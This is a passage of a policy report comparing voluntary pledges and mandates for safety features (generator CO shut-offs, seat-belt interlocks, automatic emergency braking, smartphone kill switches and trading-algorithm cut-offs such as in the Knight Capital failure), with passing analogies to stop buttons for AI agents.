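The emission limit matters as much as the lower thresholds. If a generator ran in a closed basement of 100 cubic metres and the gas mixed evenly with the air, an engine emitting 1,500 grams an hour would add roughly 220 parts per million every minute. A G300 generator would therefore stop in just under four minutes, when the room reached 800 parts per million. An engine at the UL limit would add about 22 parts per million a minute and reach the ten-minute average threshold after about twelve minutes, when the room was at around 260 parts per million.

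Like the furniture maker's hinge orders, the carbon monoxide already in the air remains after the engine stops. A person asleep in the first basement is still breathing 800 parts per million, which can be fatal over a few hours unless the gas leaks away or someone opens a door. G300 requires a signal on the generator showing why it stopped, but this does not help someone upstairs.

The shut-off can also fail to protect people because its sensor is on the generator. When the generator runs outside near an open window, the sensor may detect clean air while exhaust drifts into a bedroom. A lower emission rate still gives some protection when the shut-off doesn't trigger.

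The percentages in the table come from simulations by the CPSC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers took 511 deaths from 2004 to 2012 and modelled how the gas would have spread through similar houses if the generator had met each standard. The results assume that every generator complies and every sensor works. They are useful for comparing the two designs but do not measure lives saved since 2018.

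More of the market adopted G300, the manufacturers' own standard, than the stricter UL 2201. In its 2023 proposal, the CPSC provisionally concluded that each standard failed a different part of the legal test, because G300 would not reduce the risk enough and substantial compliance with UL 2201 was unlikely. The agency proposed a mandatory rule with an emission limit and shut-off thresholds close to UL's.

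The first conclusion is debatable. A standard that prevents 87% of deaths might well count as "adequate", particularly since the mower rule was expected to prevent or lessen only 77% of blade injuries. But the remaining 13% of 70 annual deaths is about nine people a year, and a stricter standard that makers could already meet would have saved most of them. The generator proposal was not among those the Commission withdrew in September 2025.

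### Why the outcomes differed

Cost explains part of the difference. The mower stop added at most about 30% to the price of a basic model, and Congress soon allowed a cheaper version. Contact detection could more than double the price of a basic saw. For a generator, a sensor that cuts the ignition is fairly cheap, while a cleaner engine may need fuel injection and a catalyst. Unsurprisingly, makers preferred the standard that required only the sensor.

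Cost alone would not have stopped the saw rule, though, because the CPSC estimated that its benefits would far exceed its costs. But opponents could also argue that, because of the patents, the rule would give one company power over its competitors, and the CPSC could not rebut that with its estimates. Mower makers had no comparable complaint, since they could either use a brake-clutch or stop the engine, and several suppliers made clutches.

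The existence of two standards was central to the generator dispute. If there had been only one, the agency could have asked whether it was good enough and whether firms followed it. Instead, makers cited the wide support for the weaker standard, while the agency cited the protection offered by the stronger one. Saw makers had a similar but smaller advantage, because they could show that they complied with a standard on guards that did not require contact detection.

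Uptake figures were informative only when considered together with what the standard required. Mower makers had complied almost universally with their own standard's shield-strength test but resisted a requirement that blades stop within three seconds. A mandate also makes uptake easier to check, because mower makers must certify their products based on tests and keep the records. The CPSC estimated in a November 2025 filing that the mandate covers about 34 suppliers, few enough for an agency to follow.

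Congress took a more direct route with automatic garage doors, which can trap and crush a child. In 1990 it made a voluntary UL standard on entrapment mandatory for openers made from January 1991. It also gave UL until June 1992 to require an additional protective feature. If UL didn't, the CPSC would have to write the requirement itself by the end of that October. UL still writes the technical details, and its revisions become part of the federal rule automatically unless the CPSC objects within 30 days.

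## Seat-belt interlocks and automatic braking in cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles in the United States, required a seat-belt interlock on 1974-model cars. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and Congress barred the requirement in October 1974, sixteen years before it made the garage-door standard compulsory. When automatic emergency braking arrived four decades later, NHTSA first tried persuasion, and twenty carmakers promised to install it without a rule.

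### A car that would not start

The interlock rule took effect on 15 August 1973. Cars already had a reminder for unfastened belts, but drivers had learned to bypass it. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the two most popular methods were leaving the belt fastened and tucked behind the seat, and tying a knot in it so it stayed pulled out. Supporters of the interlock expected it to prevent both, because the driver had to sit down before fastening the belt. A warning also sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

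According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, carmakers had only about six months to install the system, and it had faults. The front passenger seat sensor could register luggage or a bag of groceries as a person and keep the car from starting. A bypass button for such cases also sometimes failed.

In some cars, a driver could bypass the interlock by unplugging a connector. A device for bypassing it was on sale by the spring of 1974, when NHTSA's chief counsel answered a congressman whose constituent had been offered one (Schneider, 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*). Another agency letter that year explained that the standard applied only to new vehicles, so it placed no duty on someone who already owned the car (Dyson, 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*). In *Auto Seat Belts*, the conservative activist Schlafly complained that the law kept the dealer from disconnecting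 the interlock and admitted to having bypassed it anyway.

Belt use still rose, from 28% in 1973 models to 59% in 1974 models, according to Just Car Guy's *headrest and seatbelt safety law* (2019), a blog post quoting the magazine *Hot Rod*. Those figures are second-hand, but they fit a finding that Schlafly quoted from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had bypassed the interlock. The 59% and the 41% add up to 100%, so they may come from the same count.

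The gain shrank as the cars aged. A government survey a few years later, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models and about 20% in cars of all ages. Still, the interlock seems to have roughly doubled belt use at first, even with about four in ten drivers getting around it, and its problem was political opposition.

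The 1974 law barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a continuous buzzer, and it let drivers and dealers remove the systems already installed. NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement on 29 October. It instead accepted a reminder light that came on for four to eight seconds after the driver turned the key, with a sound of the same length if the driver's belt was unfastened. Carmakers could still fit an interlock, but doing so no longer counted towards compliance.

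Congress still required cars to have belts, so it was not objecting to safety equipment in general. Daily nuisance cannot fully explain its objection either, because the mower control also affects every use of the machine and is still required. But a mower stops when its user lets go, and the user was probably going to pause anyway. The interlock got in the way of ordinary use, like the guards that German metalworkers bypassed, and could leave someone stuck in a car park because of shopping on the seat. It also mainly protected the people it annoyed, many of whom had already decided against wearing a belt. It was introduced across a whole model year at six months' notice, so every buyer of a new car encountered its faults at the same time.

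### Brakes that act only in an emergency

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to monitor the road ahead, and software to work out whether a crash is imminent. On most journeys it doesn't intervene. In a 2017 Federal Register notice, NHTSA separated the technology into three functions. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

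The main evidence that automatic braking works comes from IIHS. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle in 22 states between cars with an optional system and the same models without it. The updated version of IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) reports that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 50% and rear-end crashes with injuries by 56%, compared with 27% and 20% for warning alone. A later IIHS study of General Motors vehicles, summarised in Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018), found that warning and braking together reduced these crashes by 43% and 64%.

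People who pay extra for a safety option may also drive more carefully, which would make AEB look more effective in these results than it is. This concern applies less to recent cars, most of which came with AEB as standard. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, based on data that carmakers share with the government, put the effect at 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian systems cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

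### What twenty carmakers promised

Ten carmakers committed to automatic emergency braking (AEB) in September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015). By March 2016, twenty carmakers, which together held more than 99% of the US market, had promised to make AEB standard on virtually all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022, and on those of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. "Virtually all" meant at least 95% of the vehicles a firm produced in the year starting on the deadline. Carmakers had two extra years for cars with manual gearboxes.

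IIHS (2016) set out the performance threshold for automatic braking. In track tests at 12 and 25 mph, the system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or at least 5 mph in both. The warning had to meet some of NHTSA's existing timing requirements (two of three, as the agency later explained).

This was a modest demand, since a system that slowed the car from 12 mph to 2 mph would pass even if it did nothing at 25 mph. Slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph would cut the energy of a crash by 64%, though, because that energy depends on the square of the speed. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, darkness, motorway speeds or dynamic brake support. Each firm attested to its own systems' performance.

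Until it reached the target, every firm also had to report each year how many of its vehicles had conforming AEB. NHTSA and IIHS published each firm's results by name, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports helped to monitor them. The table gives the percentages for lighter vehicles in production years ending on 31 August. They come from NHTSA's first progress report and three IIHS updates: *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

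| Maker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 84 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Subaru | 47 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 92 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 86 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
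| Maserati | 30 | 69 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 80 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 86 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| Kia | 5 | 59 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 5 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
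| Porsche | 0 | 38 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

*Figure carried over from an earlier report.

All twenty companies met the target for lighter vehicles, five of them only in the final year. The pledge had no interim milestones, so a company could do little until late and still meet it. Ford went from 6% in 2018 to 91% in 2020, and Stellantis from 43% to 96% in a single year. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are slightly misleading because Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all of its 2021 models, though the company had not reported that the systems met the pledge's threshold.

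IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised the forecast to 42,000 and 20,000. These figures are not counts of prevented crashes. The institute calculated them by multiplying its own estimate of AEB's effect by the number of cars that would get the feature sooner than under a rule. It had also brokered the pledge, so it was partly evaluating its own work, though the MITRE study independently supports its estimate of about half for AEB's effect.

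### What the 2024 standard added

In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule on automatic emergency braking. The agency finished it in 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers all new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automatic Emergency Braking Will be Required by 2029* (2024). The pledge allowed a car to hit the target as long as braking reduced its speed first. A car has about six times as much kinetic energy at 62 mph as at 25 mph.

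The system must also activate at speeds above those at which it has to prevent the crash. The motoring journalist Jerry Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that it must activate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider. It argued that existing technology could not stop a car in time from 62 mph, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *NHTSA rejects change to mandatory automatic emergency braking rule*. It also pointed to the pledge, which its members had already met. In its reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), NHTSA clarified the requirements for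 warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test, removed some unnecessary wording and denied the other requests.

Then, in January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later the Trump administration took office and ordered agencies to review pending rules. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the court paused the case in February at the government's request, and the industry did not object.

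On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main compliance date for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The agency is still taking comments, so the 2029 date stands for now, although the headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that the extension is final. The proposal would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

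The agency's reason for the delay is that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in its preliminary tests. It is also asking for evidence on false alarms, which is a fair concern given the trouble they caused for the interlock and because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since the industry had more than five years to prepare and about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But that 90% includes systems that would fail the new tests, so it doesn't resolve the agency's concern about performance. Still, if today's systems fall short on dark roads, that is also a reason to keep pressure on the industry.

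### Did the pledge succeed?

The pledge got AEB into cars but did much less to ensure that the systems were good. By 2022 most makers' standard systems earned IIHS's top rating in the old track test, well above the pledge's threshold, and the test no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. Yet most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

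Ratings probably did more than the pledge to raise performance. IIHS began testing pedestrian detection in 2019, later added night-time tests, and in 2024 introduced a faster test with motorcycle and lorry targets. Carmakers want the awards that depend on these results, and the institute can make its tests harder without anyone's consent. A pledge by AI firms to give every agent a stop button would need a similar test to support it, since the frameworks Khan examined had such controls, but some of the controls did not work reliably.

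It is harder to tell whether carmakers acted because they feared a rule. In October 2015, NHTSA agreed to start work on an AEB rule for heavy trucks, so a rule for cars was a real possibility. Three consumer groups petitioned for a car rule in January 2016, two months before the full group of twenty carmakers signed the pledge. One of the groups, Consumer Watchdog, called the pledge a secret agreement to fit weakened systems and escape regulation, though NHTSA had published minutes of the negotiations. NHTSA cited the pledge when it denied the petition in January 2017, and added that it could start a rulemaking later if necessary. This fits the theory that firms make pledges to avoid regulation, although the first ten carmakers had committed before the petition was filed.

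The threat of regulation explains why carmakers signed the pledge better than it explains why they kept it. For nearly five years after regulators denied the petition for a rule, no rule for cars was on the way, yet in that time most of the twenty companies put automatic braking in more than 95% of their new vehicles. The 2021 law requiring a rule may have encouraged the rest, but it came so close to the pledge's deadline that the effects of the two can't be separated.

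NHTSA defended the pledge by saying it would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. The agency also said rules often take six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. On that timetable, a rule begun in 2016 would have been fully in force by 2026. That rule would probably have been weaker than FMVSS 127, but an enforceable minimum would already exist.

The heavier pickups and vans are a useful check on how far firms went beyond their pledge. The pledge set no separate target for these vehicles, so a maker could reach 95% across its whole fleet and leave most of the heavy ones without AEB. In 2023 General Motors had fitted AEB to 98% of its lighter vehicles and 6% of its heavier ones, and it already met the overall target due in the 2025–26 production year. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis, the last firm to meet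 the pledge, has now fitted AEB to all its heavier vehicles, as Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already done. The institute still advises buyers to check the specification sheet.

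## The anti-theft kill switch on smartphones

Phone makers, like carmakers, signed a pledge while a mandate was under discussion, but for phones the mandate followed within months. Apple added an anti-theft lock to the iPhone in September 2013. The wireless industry promised similar tools in April 2014, and Minnesota and California had both passed laws requiring them by the end of August. The pledge and the two laws differed mainly on whether the lock had to be switched on or only available.

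### A lock that survives a reset

Most phone thieves want something they can sell, so phone networks had long tried to make stolen phones worthless. Each phone sends a 15-digit identity number to the network when it connects, and a network can blacklist the numbers of phones that owners have reported stolen. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) explains that blacklists did not stop theft because thieves could reprogram a phone with another number or sell it in a country that did not use the list. A 2012 industry report found that only eight countries had all their networks connected to the international database.

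Apple's Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's account. According to TechRadar's *iOS 7 Activation Lock means fewer thieves can be bothered to steal*, it turns on when the owner sets up Find My iPhone, a tracking service. If a thief erases the phone, it must contact Apple's servers before it will work again, and they will not activate it without the owner's username and password. Digital Trends adds that turning off Find My iPhone also requires the password. An owner who recovers the phone can reactivate it by signing in.

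The name "kill switch" is slightly misleading because the owner does not have to send a command after the theft. Some rival products did require a command, according to the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which phone makers and carriers prepared for Minnesota legislators in January 2015. LG's software, for example, blocked a factory reset only after the owner had locked the phone remotely, so a thief who kept the phone offline could presumably reset it.

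### Pressure, resistance and a pledge

In June 2013, New York's attorney general Eric Schneiderman, San Francisco's district attorney George Gascón and London's mayor Boris Johnson formed the Secure Our Smartphones Initiative to press the industry for a kill switch. A news report on the group's results, *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*, presents Apple's Activation Lock as a result of that call. However, Apple announced the feature that same month, so it had probably started work on it before the campaign formally began.

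Carriers were less willing and rejected a proposed kill switch. *Joint Statement Released from A.G. Schneiderman and D.A. Gascón* called the refusal "highly disturbing" and pointed to reports that the carriers were protecting their profits. *California Senate Bill SB962*, as introduced in February 2014, estimated that the four largest carriers had made $7.8 billion from theft and loss insurance in 2013. Customers would have less reason to buy that insurance if thieves lost interest in phones, but this does not prove why the carriers refused. Legislators dropped the estimate from the final bill.

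On 15 April 2014 the industry's trade association, CTIA (2014), announced a pledge by fourteen companies, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the four largest carriers. New models first made after July 2015 would offer a free tool that let owners erase their data remotely, lock other people out of the phone, and unlock the phone if they got it back. The tool would also prevent reactivation after a reset, as far as technically feasible.

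The pledge was probably meant, at least in part, to head off legislation. CTIA's announcement quoted a Minnesota legislator who expected the state to pass a kill-switch law as early as the following week, and a Chicago alderman sponsoring a similar measure. Some politicians were satisfied, including an Illinois state senator who said, "We got the kill switch technology solution we wanted."

Minnesota passed its law anyway, in May. California's governor signed Senate Bill 962 (SB 962) on 25 August, according to Plural's *SB 962* (2014). The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) lists Huawei, Motorola, Nokia, Sprint and T-Mobile among the bill's opponents, all of which had signed the pledge two months earlier. They objected that a mandatory lock, on by default, would remove customers' choice and hamper competition, and that separate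 state rules would cause problems for manufacturers. They also said there was no proof that a mandatory lock would deter theft better than the industry's existing efforts.

### Available, offered or switched on

| Text | What a phone must have | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 962 as introduced, February 2014 | A lock that survives a factory reset | On when sold |
| Industry pledge, April 2014 | A tool, preloaded or downloadable | Not specified |
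| Minnesota's law, May 2014 | "Antitheft functionality", preloaded or downloadable | Not specified |
| SB 962 as signed, August 2014 | A lock that survives a factory reset | Phone asks the owner to turn it on during setup |
| Updated pledge, October 2015 | The same tool as in 2014 | Not specified, but the owner must have an easy way to turn it on or off |

Minnesota's law required very little. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported the criticism that the law does not require a kill switch because it does not specify what "antitheft functionality" must do. A phone that could download a free anti-theft app would seem to comply. When Minnesota required the industry to report on how it would meet the law, the companies reproduced their pledge and listed their existing products, including a Samsung lock that worked only if the customer activated it.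 The law's wording was unchanged in Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025).

California's final text is stricter but does not require the lock to be on by default. The Assembly committee described a lock that would become operational during setup unless the user opted out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) requires only that the phone prompt the user to enable it, so someone who declines has an unprotected phone. The reason for the change may have been practical, since a lock that depends on the owner's account cannot easily be on before the owner signs in, usually after the sale.

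Under the California Code's *Section 22761* (2017), a retailer that knowingly sells a phone without the required lock risks a fine of $500 to $2,500 per phone. A chain that sold 100,000 of them would risk $50 million to $250 million in fines, so shops had a strong reason not to stock them. Only public prosecutors can sue for the penalty. Older models that their makers could not reasonably re-engineer are exempt.

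### Why the default matters

Much of the benefit of a phone lock goes to people other than the phone's owner, unlike a seat belt, which protects the person who wears it. The owner of a stolen phone may never get it back, even if it is locked. Locks protect owners by deterring thieves, who expect a stolen phone to be worthless.

Suppose a thief can sell an unlocked phone for $200 and a locked one for $40 as parts. If 30% of phones have the lock, the average stolen phone is worth $152 to the thief. If 90% have it, the average falls to $56. Each owner who turns on the lock lowers that average slightly, but most of the benefit goes to other owners, so too few will turn it on. The Assembly committee made the same point by comparing the lock to vaccination, which can require coverage of 80 to 95% to stop a disease from spreading.

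Many owners skipped simple precautions. In a national survey, Consumer Reports (2015) found that only 46% had set a screen lock with at least a four-digit PIN. Activation Lock was also opt-in at first, but PYMNTS reports that Apple made it the default with iOS 8 in September 2014. The governor had signed SB 962 only weeks earlier, too late for the signature to have caused the change, although the bill had been before the legislature since February. No published figures seem to show how many owners had the lock on before and after the change, so the effect of the default is uncertain.

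Federal regulators considered the same question but did not make a rule. In June 2015, an advisory committee to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recommended that locking and remote erasure be on unless the user turned them off. According to Broadcasting & Cable's *Wireless Companies Update Anti-Theft Tools*, an industry spokesperson then said the revised pledge would make it simpler to keep tools in their "default-on" state. But the revision published by CTIA (2015) promised only that owners could readily enable or disable the tool, not that it would be on by default.

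### How much of the fall in theft came from the lock

In February 2015, Schneiderman, Gascón and Johnson released police figures for their three cities. Between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone robberies fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, while robberies of all mobile phones fell by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco. In London, thefts of smartphones from the person fell by 40% and smartphone robberies by 38% in the year before October 2014, compared with the year before October 2013. The officials credited the kill switch, which they had campaigned for.

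Part of the decline must have had another cause. If iPhones made up half of the phones stolen at the start, roughly their share in London, then robberies of other phones fell by about 7% in New York and 14% in San Francisco. Some of those phones had their own locks, but most manufacturers had not yet introduced one that survived a reset.

The gap between iPhones and other phones is also an unreliable measure of the lock's effect, because some thieves may have switched brands. Earlier figures for San Francisco showed iPhone thefts down 38% and Samsung thefts up 12%. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, objected that such percentages don't show how many phones of each brand thieves took. If the city had started with 1,000 iPhone thefts and 200 Samsung thefts, for instance, iPhone thefts would have fallen by 380 and Samsung thefts would have risen by only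 24.

The closest thing to a controlled study is the Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), an analysis of London police records that the British government published. It compared daily thefts of iPhones and Samsung phones before and after Apple released the lock. By early January 2014, there were 3 to 15 fewer iPhone thefts a day than the existing trend predicted, a statistically significant difference. Thieves took almost 100,000 phones in London in 2013, more than half of them iPhones, so this was a reduction of roughly 2 to 11%.

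Three to 15 thefts a day is about 1,100 to 5,500 a year. The three officials said London had 20,000 fewer victims a year, so this would explain about 5% to 27% of the fall. The true share could be higher, because the study covered less than four months, before Apple turned the lock on by default and when many thieves may not have known about it. Samsung was also an imperfect comparison because it had introduced its own anti-theft features in 2013.

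Increased policing is the most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in thefts. London's police began sending extra patrols to theft hotspots in February 2013, and Johnson credited both the patrols and the lock. San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77% fall in smartphone thefts after a federal grant paid for more officers on its system. Results also varied by city. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites police data showing that iPhone thefts fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, but rose by 32% in Seattle.

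The California law is even harder to credit for the drop in thefts. In 2017 Gascón's office said smartphone robberies in San Francisco had fallen by 50% from their 2013 peak because of the legislation, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?* But the office had earlier reported that the drop was already 27% by December 2014, six months before the law applied to any phone. The law may have helped bring the lock to cheaper Android phones, where it had been spreading slowly.

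The evidence for car immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without the right key, is much stronger. *Crime opportunity theory*, a review of research on how opportunities affect crime, describes a study that compared cars with factory-fitted immobilisers to a matched group without them. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 80%. No comparable study of phones seems to exist, and one would now be hard to do because nearly every new phone has a lock.

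### What thieves did next

Some direct evidence suggests that the lock made stolen phones harder to sell. London police intelligence indicated that it had lowered the black-market price of some iPhones. Farrell found a Canadian recycling firm that offered more than $200 for many smartphones but would not pay for an Apple device until the seller had disabled Find My iPhone. The firm had no apparent way to check whether the seller owned the phone, so the lock, rather than any check by the firm, made it harder to sell a stolen iPhone there.

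A locked phone still has a screen, a camera and a battery, and people sold locked phones on eBay. Commsrisk reported that thieves could also reinstall the software on some disabled phones. Some thieves trick the owner into removing the lock by sending a text message that appears to come from Apple, says the missing phone has been found, and links to a fake sign-in page. Others watch someone type a passcode in a bar and then steal the phone, because for years the passcode was enough to change the account password and turn off the lock.

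Apple responded in January 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places, this feature requires the owner's face or fingerprint for sensitive changes and imposes an hour's wait before anyone can change the account password. Users at first had to turn it on themselves, which recreated the old problem with defaults. Later that year Apple extended Activation Lock to parts, so that a repaired iPhone can detect a component from a locked phone and restrict its calibration. Unlike metalworkers who bridge a guard switch, usually just to get on with the job, thieves profit from defeating the lock, so makers will probably have to keep adding such measures.

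### Misuse by attackers and governments

Anyone who obtains an owner's password can use the kill switch to lock the owner out. In May 2014 attackers remotely locked iPhones and iPads in Australia and demanded money to unlock them. A month earlier, CTIA's president had warned that hackers might exploit a "trap door" and argued that makers should be free to use different technologies for that reason. Variety would limit how many phones a single flaw could affect, but it would not help someone whose password had been stolen. The phone chipmaker Qualcomm offered a lock that checked commands in hardware, partly to make malicious locking harder.

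SB 962 requires that the owner be able to reverse the lock, and only the owner or someone the owner chooses may turn off the kill switch. A locked phone may still call 911 and receive emergency alerts, so the law in effect defines a safe state for it. People who opt out can also avoid the location tracking that comes with some of these tools.

SB 962 requires any government agency that asks a company to use the lock to interrupt communications to follow an existing statute, Section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which generally requires a judge's order except in an emergency. California adopted that section after the Bay Area's transit system, BART, cut mobile service in its stations in 2011 to disrupt a protest. BART later supported SB 962.

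This protection covers requests from government agencies, but the law sets no security standard for the servers that control the lock. Owners have to trust the phone maker to keep attackers out and to refuse improper demands from other governments. Government-ordered shutdowns of AI systems raise the same concern.

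## Kill switches for trading algorithms

Trading software resembles an AI agent more closely than mowers, cars or phones do. It acts through accounts at other firms, much faster than a person could, and a completed trade usually stands even if it was a mistake. A kill switch therefore has to work quickly, and the firm may still be left holding millions of shares it never meant to buy. US stockbrokers have had a legal duty to control this risk since 2011. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two large failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022.

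### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

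The fault was several years old. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the function, if run, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

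In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

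After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

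### Why staff did not halt the router sooner

Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell which system was responsible because the account held trades from several sources. Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

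Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the bug while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight eventually stopped the router, so it evidently could. But it had not decided what evidence would justify a stop or who should order one, which are two of the questions Perez raises about AI systems. The technicians tried to fix the router when they should have cut it off first.

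An automatic limit would not have depended on staff judgement. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed the limit within the first second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

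### A rule was already in force

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

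Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically.

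The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. Knight also had reason to check its systems more carefully after October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

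Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it cannot have added much to the financial incentive Knight already had. The order was probably more useful for showing other brokers what "reasonably designed" meant in practice.

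### Cut-offs held by different firms

An order can pass through several firms before it becomes a trade, and each has a chance to stop it.

| Control | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Trading firm | Blocks an order before it leaves, for example because it is too large or too far from the market price |
| Kill function | Trading firm | Cancels orders that the firm has sent but that have not yet become trades |
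| Broker's cut-off | Broker that gives the firm access to the exchange | Blocks or cancels the client's orders, stops the flow of new ones or withdraws access |
| Exchange's cut-off | Exchange | Cancels a member's open orders in certain circumstances |

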